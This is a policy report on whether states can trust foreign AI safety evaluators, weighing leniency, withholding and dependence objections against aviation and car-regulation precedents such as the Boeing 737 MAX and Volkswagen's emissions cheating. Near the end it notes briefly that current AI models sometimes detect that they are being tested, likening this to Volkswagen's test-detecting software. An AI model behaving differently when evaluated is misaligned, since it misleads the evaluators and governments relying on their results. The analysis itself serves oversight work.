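# Sovereignty and conflict-of-interest objections to relying on foreign AI evaluators

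## What does it mean to rely on a foreign AI evaluator, and what are the objections?

A country relies on a foreign AI evaluator when it uses tests run by an organization in another country to judge how dangerous AI models are. Countries do this because AI development is concentrated. Firms in the United States and China build most of the leading models, while the risks affect every country, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. A government that wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon must either test the model or trust someone else's assessment. Most governments can't test it, so they rely on what institutes elsewhere publish, above all American and British ones.

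Critics of relying on a foreign AI evaluator point to a conflict of interest, since the testing government may want the tested firm to succeed. They also object that a state gives up some sovereignty when it cannot judge a danger for itself, even if the foreign government tests honestly. In this report, "home state" means the country where an AI developer is based and whose government can regulate, fund or restrict it. "Relying state" means a country that uses another country's test results because it cannot produce its own.

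### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A high score is cause for concern, unlike on the benchmarks that firms advertise.

An evaluator first needs access to the model. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, this requires only enough computing power. The leading American models are closed, so evaluating them requires the developer's consent. To find problems before the public encounters them, the evaluator needs pre-release access, meaning permission to test a model before its launch. Some evaluators can only type questions and read answers, while others get a version without the usual refusals or a look at the model's internal workings.

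Next the evaluator chooses test tasks. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by an international network of government evaluators, describes the steps. Evaluators first write down why they are testing and what they mean to measure. "Cyber risk" is too vague, but "finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a web server" is specific enough to test. They then look for existing tests that fit and drop those that no longer separate strong models. They also need a baseline, because a score of 10% means little until they know how human experts do. A model trained on the test questions will score higher than it should, a problem called contamination. Keeping the questions private reduces this problem, but it also prevents a relying state from inspecting the test.

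The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's full ability. A model may refuse a task or misread the instructions, so evaluators rewrite their prompts over successive runs until it performs as well as they can get it to. NAAIMES warns that an evaluation can seriously underestimate what a model can do without this work, so the guide asks evaluators to record each change and its effect. This stage matters a great deal for the charge of bias, because an evaluator who wants a gentle result can simply stop trying early, without falsifying anything, and the low score will look like evidence of a weak model.

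Scoring can be simple, as when a test checks whether a model can break into a practice server. For open-ended answers, evaluators write a marking scheme and often have another language model apply it, checking a sample of the marks against human judgement. They then report the results. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute asks for enough detail that readers can understand the results, trust them and use them responsibly. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, reports that the Canadian institute also defends "selective disclosure", under which evaluators withhold material such as weapons-related test questions and working methods for defeating a model's safeguards.

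The network's guide covers only automated tests that use existing questions. It leaves out red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards), tests of agents that carry out long tasks with tools, uplift studies (which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it), and the interpretation of results. These are large gaps here, because whether a model gives "serious help" to a would-be poisoner is mostly a matter of uplift and interpretation, where a lenient evaluator would have the most discretion.

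### Who tests for governments, and why most states cannot

The typical government evaluator is an AI safety institute, which *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes as domestic and "safety-focused, state-backed, technocratic". The two that matter most here are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had become CAISSI by October 2026. Both began as "AI Safety Institutes". In an opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Marta Granados Hernández writes that UK AISI has evaluated more than 30 leading models and has agreements for pre-release access with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She holds a Google policy fellowship at CEPA, and the institute tests Google's models, so her praise of the institute calls for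 more caution than her list of its agreements.

Governments founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network, or NAAIMES) in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. As of July 2026, AISI listed ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. CEPA reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up their own institutes, but none of them is on that list. Membership in the Network also doesn't give a country the means to test a frontier model alone. In 2024, IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggested joint funding for members that lacked resources.

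A country that wants to evaluate AI models itself needs permission to test them and qualified staff. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, UK AISI was the only evaluator outside the United States to get access, according to CEPA. Britain hired staff from DeepMind and other leading labs, but a country with no such labs nearby has few people to hire.

Money is a third, though nobody knows exactly what independent testing costs. Australia's institute started with A$29.9 million, probably to cover several years. The website Failure First compares that with a January 2026 survey by the think tank Good Ancestors, in which 77% of 139 AI safety professionals recommended at least $25 million a year and more than half wanted over $50 million. People in a field tend to favour bigger budgets for it, so the survey is at best a rough guide.

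Most states also lack laws requiring developers to undergo evaluation. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on model developers to undergo evaluation. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on their findings. A government in that position can ask a developer for access, but it has little leverage if the developer declines.

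### Three degrees of reliance

In the lightest form of reliance, officials read a published foreign report, weigh it with whatever else they know, and remain free to ignore it. Under formal acceptance, a law or a regulator treats a foreign body's result as meeting a domestic requirement, so a model tested in London needs no second test in Canberra. Under mutual recognition, a treaty or agreement binds both sides to accept each other's results. A state that came to doubt its partner's work could then not set a result aside without breaching the agreement, or at least invoking an exit clause.

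Governments that rely on foreign AI evaluators today do so almost entirely by reading their published findings. UK AISI published its evaluation of Mythos within a week, and any government could use it. Reading foreign evaluations may soon get easier. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, nine governments and nine companies agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The signatories included Britain, France, Japan, Sierra Leone, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States or China.

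Formal acceptance of foreign evaluations is at most a future prospect. Australia's prime minister announced a law in November 2026 that will require frontier AI companies operating there to allow independent evaluation of their models, Xinhua reported in *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The announcement left open whether a British or American evaluation would satisfy the requirement. If it would, Australia would go from reading foreign reports to relying on them in its law.

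No mutual recognition agreement for AI test results appears to exist as of December 2026. The Paris signatories committed to a common framework for evaluation and to making results more comparable, which would be groundwork for recognition, but none promised to accept another's results. An earlier British-American memorandum led the two countries' institutes to begin joint testing, according to AISI, but joint testing does not by itself oblige either institute to accept results the other produced alone.

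Some governments still want something deeper. In September 2026 the leaders of about twenty countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They asked for mandatory testing before release and for "trusted evaluation" to be available to countries in all regions. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. The US and China build most of the leading models, and the UK has the most active third-party institute.

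### Home-state and third-country evaluators

To Kenya or Norway, the US institute and UK AISI are both foreign evaluators. But their incentives differ when they test a model from OpenAI, because the US institute belongs to the developer's home state and UK AISI belongs to a third country.

The home state has the more obvious stake. OpenAI pays American taxes and employs American workers, and Washington may regard it as a national champion, a firm whose success the government treats as a national interest. MeriTalk reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses the American evaluator, runs an AI consortium whose tasks include both building an evaluation system and promoting US-developed AI. But a home state can also regulate the developer, so it has the best chance of getting thorough access.

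A third country has less to gain from an American firm's success, but it can test the firm's models only with permission. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, October 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had dropped a request to developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release. Access resumed, but the episode shows that it depended on Washington as well as on the firms.

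A third country may also want access to the products. In December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for mandatory independent testing, arguing that unilateral rules could restrict access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds was talking about legislation, and his remark doesn't suggest that UK AISI softens its findings. Still, a government that fears losing access has a motive, unrelated to national pride, to avoid offending the firms.

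Whether an evaluator counts as foreign depends on which developer's models it is testing, and some cases are mixed. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent company, so UK AISI is partly a home-state evaluator when it tests DeepMind's models.

### The objections, premise by premise

Leniency means testing a favoured firm less hard, or judging or reporting its results more kindly, than the evidence warrants. The objection runs:

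1. The evaluator's government gains when certain AI firms do well, or loses if it offends them.
2. That stake affects how hard the evaluator tests those firms, how it judges them, or what it reports.
3. The relying state cannot detect the effect and correct for it.
4. Therefore the relying state accepts more risk from those firms' models than it believes it is accepting.

The claim that the stake changes the evaluator's work is the one that needs evidence. Governments have interests in AI firms, but many public bodies have rules and professional habits meant to keep such interests from affecting results. The claim that the relying state cannot detect the effect is weaker for open-weight models, because other evaluators can download and retest them. The argument rests on a home-state evaluator's wish to see a national champion succeed or, for a third-country evaluator, mainly on the fear of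 losing access.

Withholding means finding a risk and not telling those who are exposed to it:

1. Evaluations sometimes uncover risks to which people in other countries are exposed.
2. The evaluator's government sometimes gains by keeping such a finding to itself, for instance because its intelligence services could use the weakness.
3. When it stands to gain in this way, it keeps the finding back.
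4. The relying state has no other way of learning of the risk in time.
5. Therefore the relying state stays exposed to dangers that a foreign government already knows about.

This objection assumes that an evaluator with a reason for secrecy will act on it, which is doubtful. Some secrecy does not harm the relying state. For example, a report can leave out the test questions and still warn that a model helps with nerve agents. The objection is that the evaluator might withhold the warning itself. The Paris promise does not rule this out, because it covers only "non-sensitive findings" and the text does not define "sensitive". CEPA reports that the United States has also run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026. A third-country evaluator is not automatically safer. Britain, for example, belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network with the United States and may have reasons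 to protect an ally's secrets.

Epistemic dependence means having to accept another party's judgement because one cannot check it oneself. This objection does not accuse the evaluator of anything:

1. The relying state can neither repeat the foreign evaluator's test nor tell whether the evaluator did it well.
2. It must therefore accept or reject the result on trust.
3. A state that decides on serious public dangers in this way loses control over its own decisions, or loses over time the ability to judge such dangers.
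4. Therefore reliance harms the relying state even when every result is correct.

States constantly depend on foreign expertise, mostly without complaint, so a critic has to explain what a state loses by relying on foreign AI testing and why this is worse than other kinds of reliance. Part of the answer is a judgement about the value of self-government, which data cannot settle. Evidence could show whether states that rely on others make worse decisions and whether they stop building their own skills. It matters little here whether the evaluator is in the developer's home state or a third country, since a state that cannot check the US institute's work cannot check UK AISI's either.

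### Bad tests and different worries

A test can mislead a state that relies on it even if none of this is true. Drawing on the International AI Safety Report, Tiedrich (2026) writes in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* that today's evaluations often fail to predict how models perform in the real world. Models can produce inflated results, and test conditions can differ too much from actual use. These are scientific problems that better methods would fix.

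If an evaluator is biased, its errors should favour some models over others. If it underrates the dangers of every firm's models about equally, the likely cause is poor elicitation or poor tests. If it underrates only its own country's models, leniency becomes a serious possibility, but uneven skill can also skew results. For example, an evaluator that works closely with domestic developers may know how to get the most out of their models, and would then tend to find more danger in them than in foreign models, even if it were impartial.

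Governments also disagree in good faith about which risks to test for. AISI notes that France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish what decision their work will inform and for whom. UK AISI's work will usually inform decisions made in London. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* similarly argues that a group of like-minded, technically strong countries can write standards quickly, but those standards reflect the group's own values and appetite for risk, and other countries have less reason to regard them as legitimate.

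An institute might test thoroughly whether a model helps with biological weapons but never check how it answers medical questions in Swahili. Kenya may have good reason to want the Swahili test, and could run it itself through ordinary public access to the model. The lack of a Swahili test doesn't show whether the biological weapons test was fair to OpenAI's competitors or honestly reported.

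## Do regulators go easy on their own country's aircraft and car makers?

The leniency objection assumes that a government's stake in a firm changes how its evaluators work. AI testing is too new to show whether this is true, but governments have approved aircraft and cars for generations, and other countries have relied on those approvals. American and German regulators both let serious faults through in products from their leading manufacturers, Boeing and Volkswagen. Investigators later found that regulators were too close to the manufacturers, short of staff or not checking for the faults. They found much less evidence that nationality itself was the cause.

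### How Boeing came to check its own work

A new aircraft design needs a type certificate, which is a regulator's finding that the design meets the safety rules. Boeing gets its certificates from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA doesn't have the staff to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate certification work this way, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned that review after two 737 MAX crashes. The review team came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU.

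The FAA used to keep more control over the work it delegated. It appointed the company engineers who acted for it, and each dealt regularly with an FAA contact. Under a later programme, Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing chose the roughly 1,500 engineers, and Boeing managers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, cites an engineer who had worked under both arrangements. He said that engineers under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check "is no longer there."

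Boeing still paid these engineers' salaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey, conducted while the company was seeking approval for the 737 MAX, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure" in their work for the FAA, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. It had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the job. The FAA at first let Boeing approve about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how a manufacturer will prove that each system is safe. It let Boeing approve more of them as the project went on.

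### How MCAS escaped a full review

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its new engines and other changes affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, but in 2016 it extended the software to low-speed flight and let it move the stabilizer farther. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, so one broken sensor could trigger it.

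The FAA missed the danger through a series of small omissions. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a "new function" might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the engineers authorised to act for the FAA approved this. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds, but one of its test pilots needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Several of the FAA's delegates at Boeing knew about this but didn't tell the agency, and no rule specifically required them to.

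The FAA initially kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing. Boeing then redesigned the system in March 2016 without updating the affected certification plans or notifying the FAA office that oversaw it. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they didn't pass the information on. As a result, the FAA group responsible for pilot training didn't know that Boeing was making MCAS more powerful when it agreed to remove the system from the pilots' manual.

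The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The team had the benefit of hindsight, but it included regulators from countries with no stake in excusing or blaming the FAA. By contrast, the FAA's own office found no breach of the rules by Boeing in a draft review it wrote in February 2019, after the first crash.

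### From an American certificate to a worldwide grounding

The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017, and Malindo Air, a Malaysian airline, carried the first passengers two months later. Foreign regulators normally "validate" an American certificate by examining selected features and accepting the FAA's findings on the rest. This saves a lot of duplicated work, but it meant that Indonesian and Ethiopian regulators relied on the FAA, which in turn relied on Boeing. The EU's regulator also validated the MAX, even though Europe had a commercial reason to find fault with it because Airbus competes with Boeing.

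A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to revise their instructions for handling a runaway stabilizer. Its staff then estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the worldwide fleet would have another 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll aboard the two aircraft to 346. The public did not learn of the FAA's estimate until the House committee disclosed it in December 2019.

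The United States, Boeing's home country, was the last to ground the 737 MAX, although the regulators with the least at stake commercially did not all move first. China grounded its fleet on 11 March. The same day, the FAA told the rest of the world that it had no data on which to act. By the end of 12 March, Singapore, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and the EU regulator had grounded the aircraft. Canada followed early the next day, leaving the United States as the only holdout, FlightGlobal reported. Fortune (2019) pointed out that Britain and Australia had broken a decades-old convention of following the FAA's lead.

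On the evening of 12 March, the FAA's acting head said he saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no foreign authority had supplied data that would justify it. The evidence that changed the agency's mind came largely from Boeing. On the morning of 13 March, company officials showed the FAA's safety chief that the flight paths of the two aircraft that had crashed matched. They also told him about a part from the wreckage which indicated that the flaps were up, as MCAS requires to operate. The FAA received better satellite data that morning too, and it grounded the MAX at three in the afternoon.

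There is a reasonable defence of this delay. The FAA prided itself on acting only on data, so it wanted evidence that the aircraft was unsafe before grounding it. The other regulators had little data when they acted, but they wanted the aircraft grounded until it was shown to be safe. However, the FAA had known since the autumn that MCAS was a primary cause of the first crash, so a second crash of a nearly new aircraft, minutes after take-off, was itself quite strong evidence. Most of the risk was also abroad, since American airlines flew 74 of the 387 MAX aircraft in service, fewer than the 97 in Chinese fleets.

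### What Europe and the US Congress changed

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) stopped relying on the FAA's assessment of the MAX. It told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating any of that work, and would review the flight controls more broadly. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021. EASA added its own conditions, including a procedure that lets pilots silence a false stall warning. A regulator that had relied on a foreign one was therefore able to take back the work, but EASA did so only after two crashes, and few other regulators have engineers as capable.

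Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. Except in routine matters, it may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and managers who interfere with employees doing the FAA's work face penalties.

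These reforms dealt mainly with certification and left much of the old relationship in place. Four years later, the US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General reviewed how the FAA supervised Boeing's factories. It concluded in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that those processes "are not effective".

### Volkswagen and the approval that bound a continent

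EU law on cars went further than the conventions of aviation, requiring every member state to allow the sale of any car model that another member state had approved. A manufacturer could choose which national authority to apply to, and it paid the laboratory that ran the tests. Volkswagen applied to Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, the KBA, for its own-brand diesel cars.

The official emissions test took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern and switched the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars gave off many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Nobody at the KBA had to falsify a reading for the cars to pass, because the test was predictable. An approval based on it was valid across the EU.

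Outsiders exposed the cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment. The engineers reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then investigated. Volkswagen offered a software fix, but California tested it and found it inadequate. The regulators refused to approve the next year's models, and in September 2015 the company admitted cheating. The cheating software was in about 11 million cars worldwide, most of them in Europe.

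Authorities across the EU had the same clue as the German regulator, so a wish to protect a German firm doesn't fully explain the failure to investigate. The European Commission's own research centre had measured high emissions from diesel cars on the road years earlier, yet a European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that neither the Commission nor any member state had looked for cheating software before the American announcement. France and Italy also had large diesel manufacturers, so perhaps none of these governments wanted to be the first to look. Countries without a car industry had no manufacturers to protect, but they seem to have assumed that the state that approved a car was checking it.

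Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, keeps the rule that an approval from one member state is valid in all of them, but it lets more public bodies check those approvals. National authorities must test a minimum number of cars already on the market, roughly one for every 40,000 new registrations. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. It also assesses the national authorities that grant approvals. A small member state still can't refuse a car merely because it distrusts the KBA, but it no longer has to rely on the KBA to find mistakes in its own approvals.

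### Favouritism, capture or too few engineers

The House committee's staff called the MAX a case of "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They had evidence beyond MCAS. FAA managers approved the MAX's rudder cable against the advice of at least 18 agency officials, who thought fragments from a failed engine could cut it. In 2019 the FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected the removal of lightning protection from the 787's wings. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the protection. It appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later.

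The committee titled its chapter on these episodes "History of FAA Bias Favoring Boeing", and "bias" is a fair word for some of them. But all the episodes concern Boeing, and the committee did not compare them with the FAA's treatment of foreign manufacturers in similar positions, so it did not show national favouritism. That comparison would be hard to make because EASA does the main certification work on Airbus aircraft and the FAA only validates the result. FAA staff blamed pressure from industry. In a survey of the agency's safety organisation, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the organisation's staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

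The multinational team reported that letting a manufacturer approve its own certification plans did not appear to be widespread among the other companies to which the FAA delegates work, although the team had not studied them exhaustively. Most of those companies are American, so if they didn't get the same freedom, Boeing's size and closeness to the FAA explain its treatment more than its nationality does.

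Bias isn't needed to explain much of the failure. According to AVweb, a DOT Office of Inspector General audit of the MAX's certification concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance did not deal properly with new technology in an old design, which led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. American rules let a manufacturer update an existing type by showing that the changed parts, and the parts they affect, are safe, without a reassessment of the whole aircraft. Boeing's description of MCAS was scattered over several revised documents, and an office with two technical people per aircraft programme was poorly equipped to piece it together.

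The FAA has also acted against Boeing when the evidence was plain. It grounded the 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). But an FAA engineer had proposed a steel case for the batteries during certification, and according to a former colleague's testimony, managers left the decision to Boeing's delegates, who decided against it. The FAA required the case after the fires. In this instance, the FAA seems to have deferred to Boeing until something went wrong in public.

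Cars offer a better test of whether nationality matters, because the same American agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), oversees domestic and foreign brands. From 2009 the US government owned a large part of General Motors (GM). Critics later asked whether that ownership had led regulators to overlook the company's faulty ignition switches, according to Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014). They offered no finding that it had, and GM had built all the cars in question before its reorganisation in 2009. In a poll described by The Truth About Cars, 48% of Americans thought the government's stake in GM and Chrysler gave it a conflict of interest in regulating their competitors, but only 25% thought officials had criticised Toyota in order to help GM.

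A Brookings commentary suggested that the same agency was too soft on Toyota. NHTSA had blamed floor mats for cars accelerating by themselves and closed its investigation while complaints were still arriving, and the commentary pointed to close ties between the agency and the company. If that is right, foreign firms can capture a regulator too. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects*, a modelling study of carmakers and regulators, cites both Toyota and GM as firms that the American regulator found had hidden faults to avoid huge recalls. Toyota paid $1.2 billion in 2014 to settle a criminal case and GM paid $900 million in 2015, although investigators tied GM's switches to 124 deaths. GM's smaller payment could reflect bias towards a domestic firm, the credit prosecutors gave it for cooperating, or both, and two cases are too few to separate the effects.

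### When the foreign regulator has a motive of its own

A country that distrusts the home state's regulator might look to a rival country's regulator, but rivals have interests of their own. Beijing grounded the 737 MAX during a trade war with Washington, while a Chinese state company was developing a competing airliner. FlightGlobal observed that people could at first attribute the decision to politics. The South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* described it as a sign that the FAA was no longer the world's only authority. PaxEx.Aero (2019), an aviation blog, said at the time that politics was highly unlikely to be the reason. The decision left Chinese airlines with idle aircraft, and it was correct. China was also among the last large markets to resume flights, in January 2023, two years after Europe, which is harder to explain by safety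 alone.

American regulators faced similar suspicions over Volkswagen, which paid well over $15 billion in fines, buybacks and repairs in the United States. The best evidence against a purely national motive is their treatment of Cummins, an American engine maker. In 2024 Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion over emissions software in pickup trucks, the largest civil penalty ever under the US Clean Air Act and more than Volkswagen's $1.45 billion civil penalty.

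Europe is a less reassuring example. After the Volkswagen scandal, German officials accused Fiat Chrysler of using illegal software in cars that Italy had approved. Italy replied that the cars were legal, and the European Commission mediated, then opened proceedings against Italy in 2017. Germany may well have been right about Fiat, but it had not scrutinized Volkswagen in the same way a few years earlier. Governments whose national companies compete can be useful critics of each other's firms, provided that someone also checks the criticism.

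### What the statistics can show

Case studies can't establish how often regulators favour domestic firms, because people investigate disasters and seldom investigate approvals that went well. A useful test would be whether regulators order fewer recalls of domestic cars than of foreign cars with equally serious faults. No published study appears to have convincingly measured favouritism towards domestic aircraft or car makers, so there is no effect size to apply to AI.

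Research on car recalls mostly addresses related questions. Geng and Shi (2024), in *Do multinationals discriminate?*, used text analysis to show that China has too few recalls of defective cars. In their model, recall decisions depend heavily on government regulation and consumers' responses, so raw recall counts can easily mislead. If foreign brands recall more cars than domestic ones in some country, the regulator may be harder on them, their cars may have worse faults, or they may be quicker to admit them.

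The data also leave out the cases most likely to show favouritism. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024), who studied American defect investigations, note that earlier research had looked almost exclusively at investigations that ended in a recall. But a lenient regulator would ignore complaints or close investigations early, as NHTSA did with Toyota. A study confined to recalls could therefore miss the favouritism and find equal treatment.

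A better design would compare how two regulators treat the same products. Suppose the American regulator acts on 40% of serious complaints about American cars and 50% of those about German cars. That could be because the German cars are worse. But if the German regulator, looking at the same models, acts on 50% of complaints about the American cars and 40% of those about the German ones, a difference in quality can't explain both results. Subtracting one regulator's gap from the other's removes the effects of car quality and of each regulator's general strictness. This method would work wherever two authorities have assessed the same products, though it wouldn't show which of them was biased.

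The closest large body of evidence comes from merger control. In 2018, Anu Bradford, Robert Jackson and Jonathon Zytnick examined more than 5,000 mergers notified to the European Commission between 1990 and 2014. They found no evidence that the Commission systematically protected European firms by blocking foreign takeovers, an accusation critics had long made based on a few famous cases. If anything, it was less likely to challenge deals with a foreign buyer. An earlier study of deals from the 1990s, by Nihat Aktas, Eric de Bodt and Richard Roll, had found that the Commission intervened more often against foreign buyers when European competitors stood to lose. Approving a merger isn't much like testing a flight-control system, but the conflicting results are a reason to be wary of inferring a general bias from memorable cases. Researchers have found clearer signs of home bias in sovereign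 credit ratings, where agencies depend more on judgement.

### What carries over to AI

The warning that applies most directly to AI is that the FAA could not assess a change Boeing hadn't told it about. A government evaluator with pre-release access likewise tests the version the developer supplies. If the developer later gives the model new tools or trains it further, the published result may describe an earlier version, much as the FAA's paperwork described an earlier MCAS. A state relying on that result should want to know which version the evaluator tested and who was responsible for reporting changes.

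If regulatory capture explains the FAA's conduct better than patriotism does, then a third-country institute that works closely with a developer could also become lenient, even if it had no fear of losing access. The Volkswagen case shows that software can detect an official test and behave well during it, which can mislead even an impartial examiner. Current AI models also sometimes detect that they are being tested.

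The Volkswagen case also shows why independent access matters. The West Virginia engineers needed only some cars and a modest grant, and they didn't have to ask anyone's permission. Open-weight models give outsiders a similar opportunity. With a closed model, outsiders can test only the public version, and the developer can restrict their accounts.

Aircraft and car approvals differ from AI evaluations mainly in their legal force. An aircraft can't carry passengers without a certificate, and EU member states had to admit a car that Germany had approved. But governments can ignore a foreign AI evaluation, and a developer can usually release a model whatever the evaluator finds. This should reduce the pressure on evaluators to be lenient, because a bad result hurts the developer less than a refused certificate would have hurt Boeing. It also limits the harm from a lenient test, as long as governments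 treat the result as one opinion among several. If governments formally accepted foreign results, AI evaluation would be much more like aircraft certification.

An evaluator's mistake can be harder to detect and correct in AI than in aviation. After two similar MAX crashes within five months, every regulator worldwide knew the FAA had missed something, and each could ban the plane from its own airspace. If an evaluator underrates a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, there may be no small, visible failure to reveal the mistake, and no government can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

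## What stakes do testing governments have in the AI firms they test?

The American and British governments buy from the AI firms whose models they test, court them for investment and need their cooperation to test new models before release. These ties are conflicts of interest because they give officials reasons to prefer lenient results, but they don't show that anyone has produced one. AI firms also have leverage that Boeing lacked, because a developer that dislikes its results can usually stop cooperating.

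### Governments as customers

In July 2025 the US Defense Department's digital and AI office (CDAO 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build AI agents for military, intelligence and office work. The following month OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered their chatbots to civilian agencies for $1 or less.

Britain buys from some of the AI firms it tests. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million cloud-computing contract with Google. The Ministry of Justice bought ChatGPT for 2,500 officials that October, and in January 2026 the government picked Anthropic to help build an assistant for job seekers.

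These sums are small for companies with billions of dollars in yearly sales. The government probably has more at stake, because a department that has built its work around one model would find it costly and embarrassing to learn that the model was unsafe.

But a buyer also wants to know what is wrong with a product. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the government's purchasing agency to help evaluate models during procurement.

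A government buyer's motive to find faults is strongest before the purchase, when a bad result saves it money. The motive covers only risks that affect the buyer. The Pentagon needs to know whether Claude will fail in an operation, but it has less need to know whether the public version would help someone in Nairobi make a toxin.

### Shares, data centres and exports

A government that owned part of a developer could lose money if a bad test result lowered the firm's value. In June 2026 President Trump said the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, but Anthropic was not taking part. By July OpenAI had discussed handing over a 5% stake, according to a Financial Times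 report relayed by BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as being at an early stage.

The idea was plausible, as the US government had taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. But a proposal does not give the government a stake in an AI firm, and even when it did own part of General Motors, this led to suspicions of favouritism rather than proof.

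The US government has a political stake in the firms' growth. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion of private money in American data centres, at the White House with OpenAI's chief executive. That July he ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of American AI packages that combine chips, models and software. The testing institute is part of the same department. If it reported that an American model could help someone build a weapon, the export officials' job would become harder.

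The commerce secretary oversees the institute's leadership and budget, and a director who wants to keep the job and the funding can guess which findings will be unwelcome. Staff might then choose cautious wording or put off a test even if no one orders them to.

In 2025, Britain's technology department likewise ran UK AISI while trying to attract AI investment. During Trump's state visit that September, Microsoft pledged $30 billion for Britain over four years, and Google had just pledged £5 billion. No one has shown that either pledge depended on a test result, but the minister responsible for the institute had a strong interest in good relations with both companies.

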